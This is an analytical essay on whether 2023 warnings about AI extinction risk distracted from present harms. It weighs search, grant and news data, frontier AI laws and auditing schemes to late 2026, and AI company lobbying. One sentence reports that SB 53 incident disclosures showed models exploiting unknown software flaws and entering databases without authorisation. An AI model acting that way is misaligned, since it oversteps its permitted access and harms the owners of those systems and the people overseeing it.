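Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Erich Grunewald's December 2023 analysis for evidence about what people and funders did. Grunewald disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms. He complained that both sides had been asserting their views without checking them, and he considered each piece of his own evidence weak on its own.

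He first examined whether Google searches for present AI harms, or for the people and organisations who work on them, had fallen when searches for existential risk from AI rose, using data since January 2022. His simple statistical model tried to account for general interest in AI, which raises searches for all related topics. He measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a series usually fluctuates. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from its median to about its 62nd percentile.

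A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and rises of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Emily Bender. Grunewald named copyright as the possible exception to his finding of no harm, but his estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Of the 14 topics he tested, searches fell for two and rose for two, and he could not distinguish the other ten from no effect.

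The model assumes that no outside factor except general interest in AI moves the different searches together, which is almost certainly false. If a Senate hearing covers both extinction and bias, searches for both will rise, and the model will treat one rise as the cause of the other. Copyright is also a poor measure, as Grunewald admits, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. In the unadjusted figures, searches for copyright and for "AI ethics" were both higher after the wave of extinction news than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that wave. This rules out a collapse of interest, but searches might have been higher still without the extinction news.

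Grunewald also found that prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and that Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump at about that time. Journalists writing about extinction needed someone to disagree, so the critics may have become better known partly because of the coverage they objected to.

The grants are more informative, because a funder can't give the same dollar to two groups. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend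 it.

These figures make it hard to believe that funders abandoned present harms in 2023. They don't settle the longer-term question, because foundations can take many months to decide on a grant and some of these decisions may predate the spring. They also don't show how funding was divided between present harms and existential risk. Good Ventures gave the Horizon fellowship programme $11.8 million that year, more than three times the combined total of the 2023 grants Grunewald lists from Ford and the MacArthur Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute and AI for the People. A critic could accept Grunewald's evidence that money for present harms did not shrink and still think the balance was badly wrong.

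*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) still maintains that funding and policy attention go to governing machines that do not exist, and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim about the public. Testing the claim about funding would require yearly grant totals for work on existential risk and on present harms, from before 2023 until well after it. A handful of grants to three organisations is not enough.

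Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language news articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. One article could count in several categories. The model's results closely matched the researchers' own on a sample they had sorted by hand.

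Of the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31.1% covered malicious use. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2%. Failures of AI systems appeared in 20.0%, but that category includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, so fewer than a fifth of the articles can have covered extinction under that heading. Within that category, right-wing outlets tended to cover mass harm or extinction, while left-wing outlets tended to cover systems that don't work properly.

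So coverage of extinction risk did not push present harms out of the news. But Allaham and colleagues pooled nearly three years of articles, so their figures can't show whether discrimination had a larger share of coverage before the spring of 2023. Their sample also excludes paywalled articles, and so leaves out many of the papers that legislators and their staff read.

### Lawmakers' time

The claim about legislators matters most for regulation, and it is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the extinction statement. *AI Safety* (2024) offers one of the few concrete examples, from the European Union's AI Act. In the first draft, from April 2021, the word "safety" mostly referred to people's health and safety. The essay argues that by the December 2023 negotiations, the wording had moved towards the safety of the AI itself, and that protecting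 people from opaque systems had "arguably" taken second place.

The timing fits the distraction charge, but it also has an obvious alternative explanation. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act predated ChatGPT, so lawmakers who wanted the act to cover general-purpose models had to add rules for them. Adding rules for powerful models doesn't remove the rules for hiring software. To show distraction, a critic would have to find a protection for people that negotiators weakened or dropped because they were busy with frontier models, not just a change in how often a word appears or what it refers to.

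Some legislators recognized the risk of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee considered catastrophe less likely but impossible to rule out. In the United States, the licensing framework proposed by Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators most committed to licensing, also covered present harms, including deepfakes and automated decisions.

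The same article on the Global Digital Compact makes a version of the argument that is more about where harms occur than when. It raises the worry that wealthy people in the global North have made their own fear of extinction the world's concern, while misinformation campaigns have already done damage in countries such as Kenya. The evidence from Grunewald and from Hoes and Gilardi does not address this, because the searches, grants and participants they studied came mostly from rich countries or related to organisations based there.

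After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Narayanan, who had argued alongside Kapoor that licensing was unworkable, wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments had tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thought that neither feared effect had occurred. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

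This is only one person's judgement, but that person has no obvious reason to want the distraction argument to fail. The benefit is also plausible. An official drafting an order because the president is alarmed about bioweapons can include a paragraph about housing discrimination, and without the alarm there might have been no order to put it in.

### Companies and the language of safety

Gebru and the *Nature* editors suspected that warnings about extinction served companies' interests, because an executive who warns about a future superintelligence looks responsible and draws attention away from the products the company is selling now. Altman's licensing proposal fits this suspicion, since it would not have required a license for any model then on the market. Swoboda and colleagues think that using extinction warnings as a distraction would be a risky strategy, because people who are frightened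 of AI may demand more regulation of it now.

Birhane and colleagues studied how companies and governments justify weak regulation, and existential risk was not among the 11 kinds of narrative they identified. They analysed 100 news articles by hand, 75 of them from Reuters, and recorded both the methods companies used to influence regulation and the narratives that served to excuse it. Such narratives appeared in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15, and then by national interest and competitiveness.

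Birhane and colleagues are very hostile to the industry and call its influence an emergency, so they had no motive to play down what companies did. Their 75 Reuters articles also came from the months around three international AI summits, including the one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news. But the sample was small, and the coding was hard to do consistently. Two people read each article, and for 35 of the 100 articles their initial lists had no method in common, so they had to settle the differences by discussion. A search for excuses for not regulating could also miss an executive who praises regulation while steering it towards products that don't exist yet.

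*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how techniques that companies present as protective affect the law. Yew and Judge borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing future law. A company that trains on synthetic data, for example, can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person. Open releases, safety tests and alignment methods (which train a model to behave as people intend) can help a company influence laws that legislators have not yet written.

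The critics' best case is safety testing. Companies call their tests rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on their voluntary commitments, which typically promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. But when a legislature considers compulsory rules, the same companies call the science "nascent". OpenAI used the word in 2023 to argue that governments should help the science mature. Amodei used it in 2024, in response to a California bill, as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Everyone then agrees that more research is needed, and companies help pay for it, but the commitments meanwhile stay voluntary.

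Voluntary commitments can also require little change from a company. When Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, it told customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude", its chatbot. Yew and Judge add that Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them. They worry that such an institute could reassure the public about a system that companies still run.

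Some companies now use alignment methods in which AI systems judge, with little human involvement, whether other AI systems behave well. Yew and Judge found European Parliament documents that described one of these methods, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as ensuring that a model follows its rules. An official who believes that may see less need for human oversight and may overlook the many low-paid workers who label data and check answers. Automation can also make it harder to establish who is liable when a check fails.

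Yew and Judge don't argue that any of these techniques is useless, and a technique can both protect people and help a company avoid regulation. They describe weakening capture, which supports the distraction argument less than it first appears to. A company used the immaturity of safety science to soften the Californian bill, which was aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. In Yew and Judge's example of a company resisting rules on current practices, Google instead told the European Union that technologies for protecting privacy would make it difficult to meet requirements about datasets or to give regulators direct access to them.

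In these examples, companies oppose binding rules of any kind. When a legislature accepts a voluntary commitment instead of a law, campaigners against algorithmic discrimination and those concerned with extinction risk lose in the same way.

### Whether severe risks are still speculative

Much of the distraction argument relies on a contrast between harms that researchers have documented and dangers that people have imagined. If severe risks are imaginary, any attention to them is wasted, even if it takes nothing away from other problems. The contrast was sharper in 2023 than it is in late 2026.

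Present harms have continued, though their scale is uncertain. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises a recent AI safety report that lists scams, fraud, blackmail, sexual images made without consent and some misuse in cyberattacks among the harms already occurring. The safety report also warns that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remain limited. OECD work shows growing press coverage of fraud, child safety, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs, but press coverage is a poor measure of how much harm there is.

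Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two forms that severe risks can take. People could use AI to do something terrible, or an AI system could pursue its own goals against human interests. The first has become much less speculative. In 2022, researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could instead propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. A list of molecules is still a long way from a weapon. But fear of cyberattacks was one reason the US government gave for restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026, which suggests that officials took the risk seriously enough to interrupt a large American company's sales.

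Extinction caused by an AI system with its own goals is still a forecast, so no record of past incidents could confirm it. People who take it seriously have to argue from what models can do, how they behave in tests and how fast they are improving. Anyone who rejects the forecast has to explain why that evidence doesn't worry them, and pointing to discrimination or fraud doesn't explain that.

Grunewald thought the quarrel over distraction was mostly a disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. People who see a real chance of it within decades would accept some loss of attention to other problems, while people who think the chance is negligible would object to any loss. He also thought "present" and "future" were the wrong labels, because the two camps differ over how much uncertainty they will tolerate before acting, not over whether harm next year matters less than harm today. A cyberattack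 can fit both labels. If a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack harms patients now and is also an example of the misuse the white paper was meant to prevent.

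## What governments enacted from late 2023 to 2026

Two of the charges against the 2023 agenda imply predictions about legislation. If the agenda was a route to licensing, some legislature should have made developers get permission before training or releasing a model. If talk of extinction crowded out attention to present harms, frontier laws should have passed while laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring stalled. By December 2026 no US or EU law required a licence for a frontier model, although a new Senate bill would require one. Governments had passed many laws on present harms but had repeatedly delayed or vetoed rules against discrimination by automated systems, a subject on which several of the critics had built their careers.

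### Frontier rules by building block

The July white paper had three building blocks: safety standards, information for regulators, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The table lists what governments took from them in each of the main measures.

| Measure | Developers covered | What it adopts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Compulsory reports to government, voluntary standards | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
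| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Standards through a code of practice, incident reports, fines | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that cost more than $100 million to train | Safety protocols, audits, incident reports, fines | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
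| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers, on nearly the same definition as SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, an oversight office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
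| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | Annual outside audits | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (2026) | None, since it covers auditors | State recognition of outside verifiers | Passed in September 2026, voluntary for developers |

President Biden's order put the second building block into effect less than four months after the white paper appeared. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model above the threshold, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. But the order gave nobody the power to block a model's release, so a company could report that its model was good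 at designing nerve agents and still release it without breaching the order.

The reporting duties ended when President Trump repealed the order, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for quarterly reports. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets the repeal as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation of AI.

The EU's rules are more durable and much stricter. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also run tests that include adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

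A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a developer that follows the code writes a safety framework before putting a model on the market. The framework divides risks into tiers, at least one of which describes capabilities that no model has yet reached, and the developer estimates when one of its models will reach them. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act.

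The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The European Commission can also make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are close to the middle of the white paper's three levels of enforcement, one level below licensing, and the provider still decides when to release a model.

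### California's two attempts

SB 1047 would have gone further than any frontier AI law an American state has enacted. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The developer would have judged that risk itself rather than applying for a licence, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance each year. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later breaches.

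Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Jeremy Howard and Neel Guha's team had similarly objected to regulating models when the harm comes from their use. Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of what California should do.

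The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and recommends no particular bill. Companies would publish how they test their models and manage risks. Outside evaluators would check those claims, and the law would protect both them and whistleblowers. A reporting system like those regulators use for medicines would record harms that appear after release. Legislators would set thresholds according to what they wanted a rule to achieve and change them as the technology changed, replacing computation with another measure if necessary.

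Bommasani and colleagues left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and the full range of possible misuse because they understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. Proponents of the distraction argument could fairly cite these omissions. But the contributors include Deborah Raji, who had made that argument in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of licensing, and Markus Anderljung, the white paper's first author, both reviewed the draft. Reviewers don't necessarily endorse what they review, but by 2025 people from both camps were at least working on the same document, which focused on transparency rather than licensing.

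Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

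SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million for a model whose training computation cost $100 million. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, so a developer that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it has probably complied. The law relies on embarrassment, whistleblowers and what legislators do with the information developers disclose.

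Defenders of SB 53 consider the information it produces its main benefit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that hasty rules could entrench bad policy while delay leaves people exposed, and they treat SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. By the law's first anniversary, some of that evidence had arrived, showing that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into databases without authorisation. California was still working out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California study's three leaders, had by then moved to Anthropic.

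New York weakened its bill, the RAISE Act, in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that it be amended to remove the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

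In both states, legislators voted for a duty not to release dangerous models, and the governors would not accept it. If industry influence explains that, it was the kind of capture that weakens rules, since capture meant to keep out competitors would have left the strict version in place.

### Auditors instead of licences

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws on independent AI verification that states enacted in 2026. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have qualified professionals audit how they assess catastrophic risks every year. California's SB 813 lets an organisation apply to a state agency for recognition as an independent verifier by demonstrating its expertise, independence and methods, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law requires AI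 auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will pilot up to five verifiers, and Virginia has asked a commission whether independent verification is workable.

These laws shift the requirement for state approval from developers to auditors. A start-up can release a model without a Californian official's approval, but an auditor needs that approval to call itself a recognised verifier. This avoids the powerful licensing board that Howard feared, though it doesn't settle who will pay the auditors. Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to please them. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports of developers withholding details about their models and allowing very little time for tests.

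The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented them as reflecting a preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

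Kalkar and colleagues also make a version of the distraction argument that is easier to check than most. They object that legislators have designed independent verification around frontier companies and catastrophic risks, although the need for it depends on how someone uses a model. An employer that uses a model to reject job applicants may need an audit, while one that uses the same model to draft emails does not. Illinois's audits will not cover either use. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would probably gain from a wider mandate, but their description of the Illinois law is accurate.

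### Approval before release

None of the seven measures in the table requires permission to train or release a model. Critics who expected licensing to follow quickly were wrong about these jurisdictions. The white paper can reasonably be read as never having asked for quick licensing, since it called for standards and reporting first. Three years is also short compared with the decades American drug approval took to develop.

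China does require something like permission. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, the criteria include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and being reliable. The rules mostly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. Regulators published a draft in April 2023, a month before Altman's Senate testimony, so the American debate about frontier licences can't have produced them. They are evidence that a government can run an approval system for language models and that it may use one to control speech.

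By contrast, the text of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 opens by refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* both describe the order's oversight as voluntary. Alston & Bird adds that the order disclaims any power to create licences or permits for AI models.

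The framework the order sets up still looks a lot like an approval process, though Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) devises secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agency's director both sets the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" and judges which models reach it. The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners". The government has not published a definition that would let developers know in advance whether a model will count, or criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

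Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three serious frontier AI proposals available by the first week of December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

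The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Its original July version set different duties for developers of different sizes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model descriptions, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports among those duties. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would have assessed large developers every six months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

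Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create the licensing regime that critics predicted. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verifiers would test it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The order disclaims licensing, but practice can differ from the text. In June the government used export controls, not the order, to cut off public access to two Anthropic models. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. If Congress drafted it well, Schiff's bill would at least give the company written criteria and a way to appeal.

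The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would station government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models did something unintended that harmed a third party. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which no earlier bill had attempted. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promising civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

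The difference between needing approval and being open to a veto matters most when the agency is slow. An understaffed agency holds up every model if developers need approval to release, but it lets dangerous models through if developers may release unless somebody objects. Requiring government tests before release can cause delay under either rule, so the SAFE draft could feel much like a licensing requirement to a company facing a long wait for tests.

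None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Still, the prediction that the agenda would lead to licensing looks more premature than mistaken, because licensing has moved from a two-page framework by senators in September 2023 to a bill, three years later, whose sponsor can point to actual incidents.

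### Laws on present harms

The most prominent AI law that Congress passed in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, addressed a present harm. Signed by Trump in May 2025, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, while no frontier AI bill has had a vote in either chamber. Most states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes, and Britain made it an offence in 2025 to create one without consent.

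In 2023 there was almost no legislation on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York now requires companies that run them to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires similar precautions and more protection for children. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000, a right that SB 53 does not provide. In that respect SB 243, which addresses a present harm, is the stronger law, though $1,000 is a weak deterrent unless many users sue.

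The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred a company from offering companion chatbots to children unless it could rule out certain foreseeable harms. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed the 2023 licensing framework, also proposed banning AI companions for minors. Their work on frontier models evidently did not keep them from addressing chatbots.

Rules on automated decisions, such as hiring, have fared much worse. Illinois did amend its civil-rights law, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and to make them tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. In May 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and education. Legislators later postponed its start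 from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to stop it, and Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred California employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

Europe offers critics of the 2023 agenda their strongest comparison. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets welfare benefits, were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In practice, the EU gave priority to the rules that the frontier agenda had encouraged,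 while people with complaints about hiring algorithms had to wait.

There is also a more ordinary explanation for the delay. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it was under pressure to make Europe more competitive. The high-risk rules bind a very large number of employers, banks, hospitals and public bodies, whereas at most a few dozen companies make general-purpose models above the threshold. A small group of companies is easier to regulate, and politicians risk less by antagonizing it. The Act also still addresses present harms. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for general-purpose models.

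The cost to ordinary businesses also fits the American record. Sexual deepfakes have obvious victims and almost no legitimate defenders, and rules for children's chatbots burden only a handful of companies. But a discrimination law applies to any firm that sorts applications with software, and every legislator's district has some of those firms. Colorado and Virginia had no frontier law competing for attention when their discrimination rules ran into trouble, which counts against distraction as the main cause. Two states are a small sample, but they are where the distraction argument should fail if business opposition is the better explanation.

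Ideology mattered as well. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" (Federal Register, 2025), a description the administration applied to Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It must also include laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, a provision that could be used against SB 53. The order can threaten both kinds of law but can't repeal either, because overriding state law generally takes an act of Congress, as Zhang and colleagues note.

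### Two agendas in one week

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. Both governments were responding to that spring's alarm about AI, but they divided their attention very differently.

The order had a section on civil rights and others on workers, consumers and privacy. It told the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and the housing department to write guidance on discrimination by software that screens tenants. It also required reports on frontier models, so both camps got some of what they wanted, and both lost it when Trump repealed the order.

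The first day's sessions on risk at Bletchley covered four topics. Three were misuse of frontier models, unpredictable leaps in their capabilities, and loss of human control. The fourth combined bias, election interference, online safety and inequality. The declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU mentions fairness and privacy but emphasises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. More than 100 campaigners and organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit was preoccupied with remote risks and had shut out the people AI was already affecting. Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the event, said that a faulty algorithm that takes away an elderly man's health cover is existential for him.

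The campaigners were right about the 2023 agenda, but it is much harder to find a law that suffered from it. Britain has passed no frontier AI law since the Bletchley summit, so no such law displaced one on discrimination, and Parliament did legislate on deepfakes. Later summits also changed focus, with Paris in 2025 billed as a summit on AI "action" and Delhi in 2026 as one on "impact".

The Bletchley summit's most lasting product was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models but can't block their release. The institute initially planned to evaluate societal harms as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

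A critic could cite that explicit loss for work on one present harm as evidence for the distraction argument. But work on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, gained from the change, and the government justified it by national security and economic growth, not by the risk of extinction. A few months later the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By 2025 officials in both countries apparently found "safety" an awkward word, which suggests that the people who had spent 2023 warning about it no longer determined how the governments framed AI policy.

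### Bargains over state law

Nobody can observe the laws that legislators would have passed without the pause letter, extinction statement or white paper. Colorado's law might have survived intact, or it might have passed only because of fear of AI. Counting statutes can't settle which, and it gives a law that allows a $1,000 claim against a chatbot company the same weight as one that allows a €300 million fine. The record rules out the crudest version of the distraction argument, in which present harms drop off the agenda, but those harms might still have been addressed somewhat better without the three documents.

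A trade between the two kinds of rule would leave clearer evidence, and Congress came close to one in 2026. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have set federal rules for frontier models and overridden certain state AI laws. The override would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft in September offered a similar exchange. It combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

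Neither draft passed with a broad override. If one had, a state that wanted to regulate hiring software or chatbots might have had to wait for Congress, and the text would have shown what was given up to get a federal frontier law. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

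## What AI companies lobbied for once there were bills

In 2023 the leading labs could easily praise regulation because there was hardly any legislative text to object to. Once legislators had written bills, the companies' responses could show whether they wanted strict rules that would keep rivals out or weak ones that would barely burden them. Until 2025 most of the leading labs behaved as if they wanted weak rules. Anthropic increasingly asked for strict ones, so by late 2026 the dispute over whether labs were seeking regulatory capture to keep rivals out was largely about Anthropic.

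The table lists the main positions by date. "Weaker" means that a company asked for less than the text under discussion would have required.

| Date | Measure | Company | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EU AI Act | OpenAI | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default | Weaker |
| 2023 | EU AI Act | Mistral | Exemption from the rules for such models | Weaker |
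| July 2024 | SB 1047 | Anthropic | Less state power to act before harm occurs | Weaker |
| Summer 2024 | SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed the bill | Weaker |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, amended | Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Lukewarm support |
| March 2025 | Federal pre-emption | OpenAI, Google | Override state laws on frontier AI | Weaker |
| June 2025 | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Anthropic | Opposed the freeze | Stricter |
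| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Meta | Refused to sign | Weaker |
| August 2025 | SB 53 | OpenAI | Accept EU or federal commitments as compliance | Weaker |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed the bill | Support |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, amended | OpenAI, Anthropic | Welcomed it and asked for federal rules | Support |
| June 2026 | Federal law | Anthropic | Compulsory testing and power to block releases | Stricter |

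### Brussels

A month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk but could be used in high-risk ways. If officials had classified the model as high-risk, OpenAI would have faced the Act's heaviest duties regardless of how its customers used it. Google and Microsoft also lobbied to shift more of the burden to companies that use such models.

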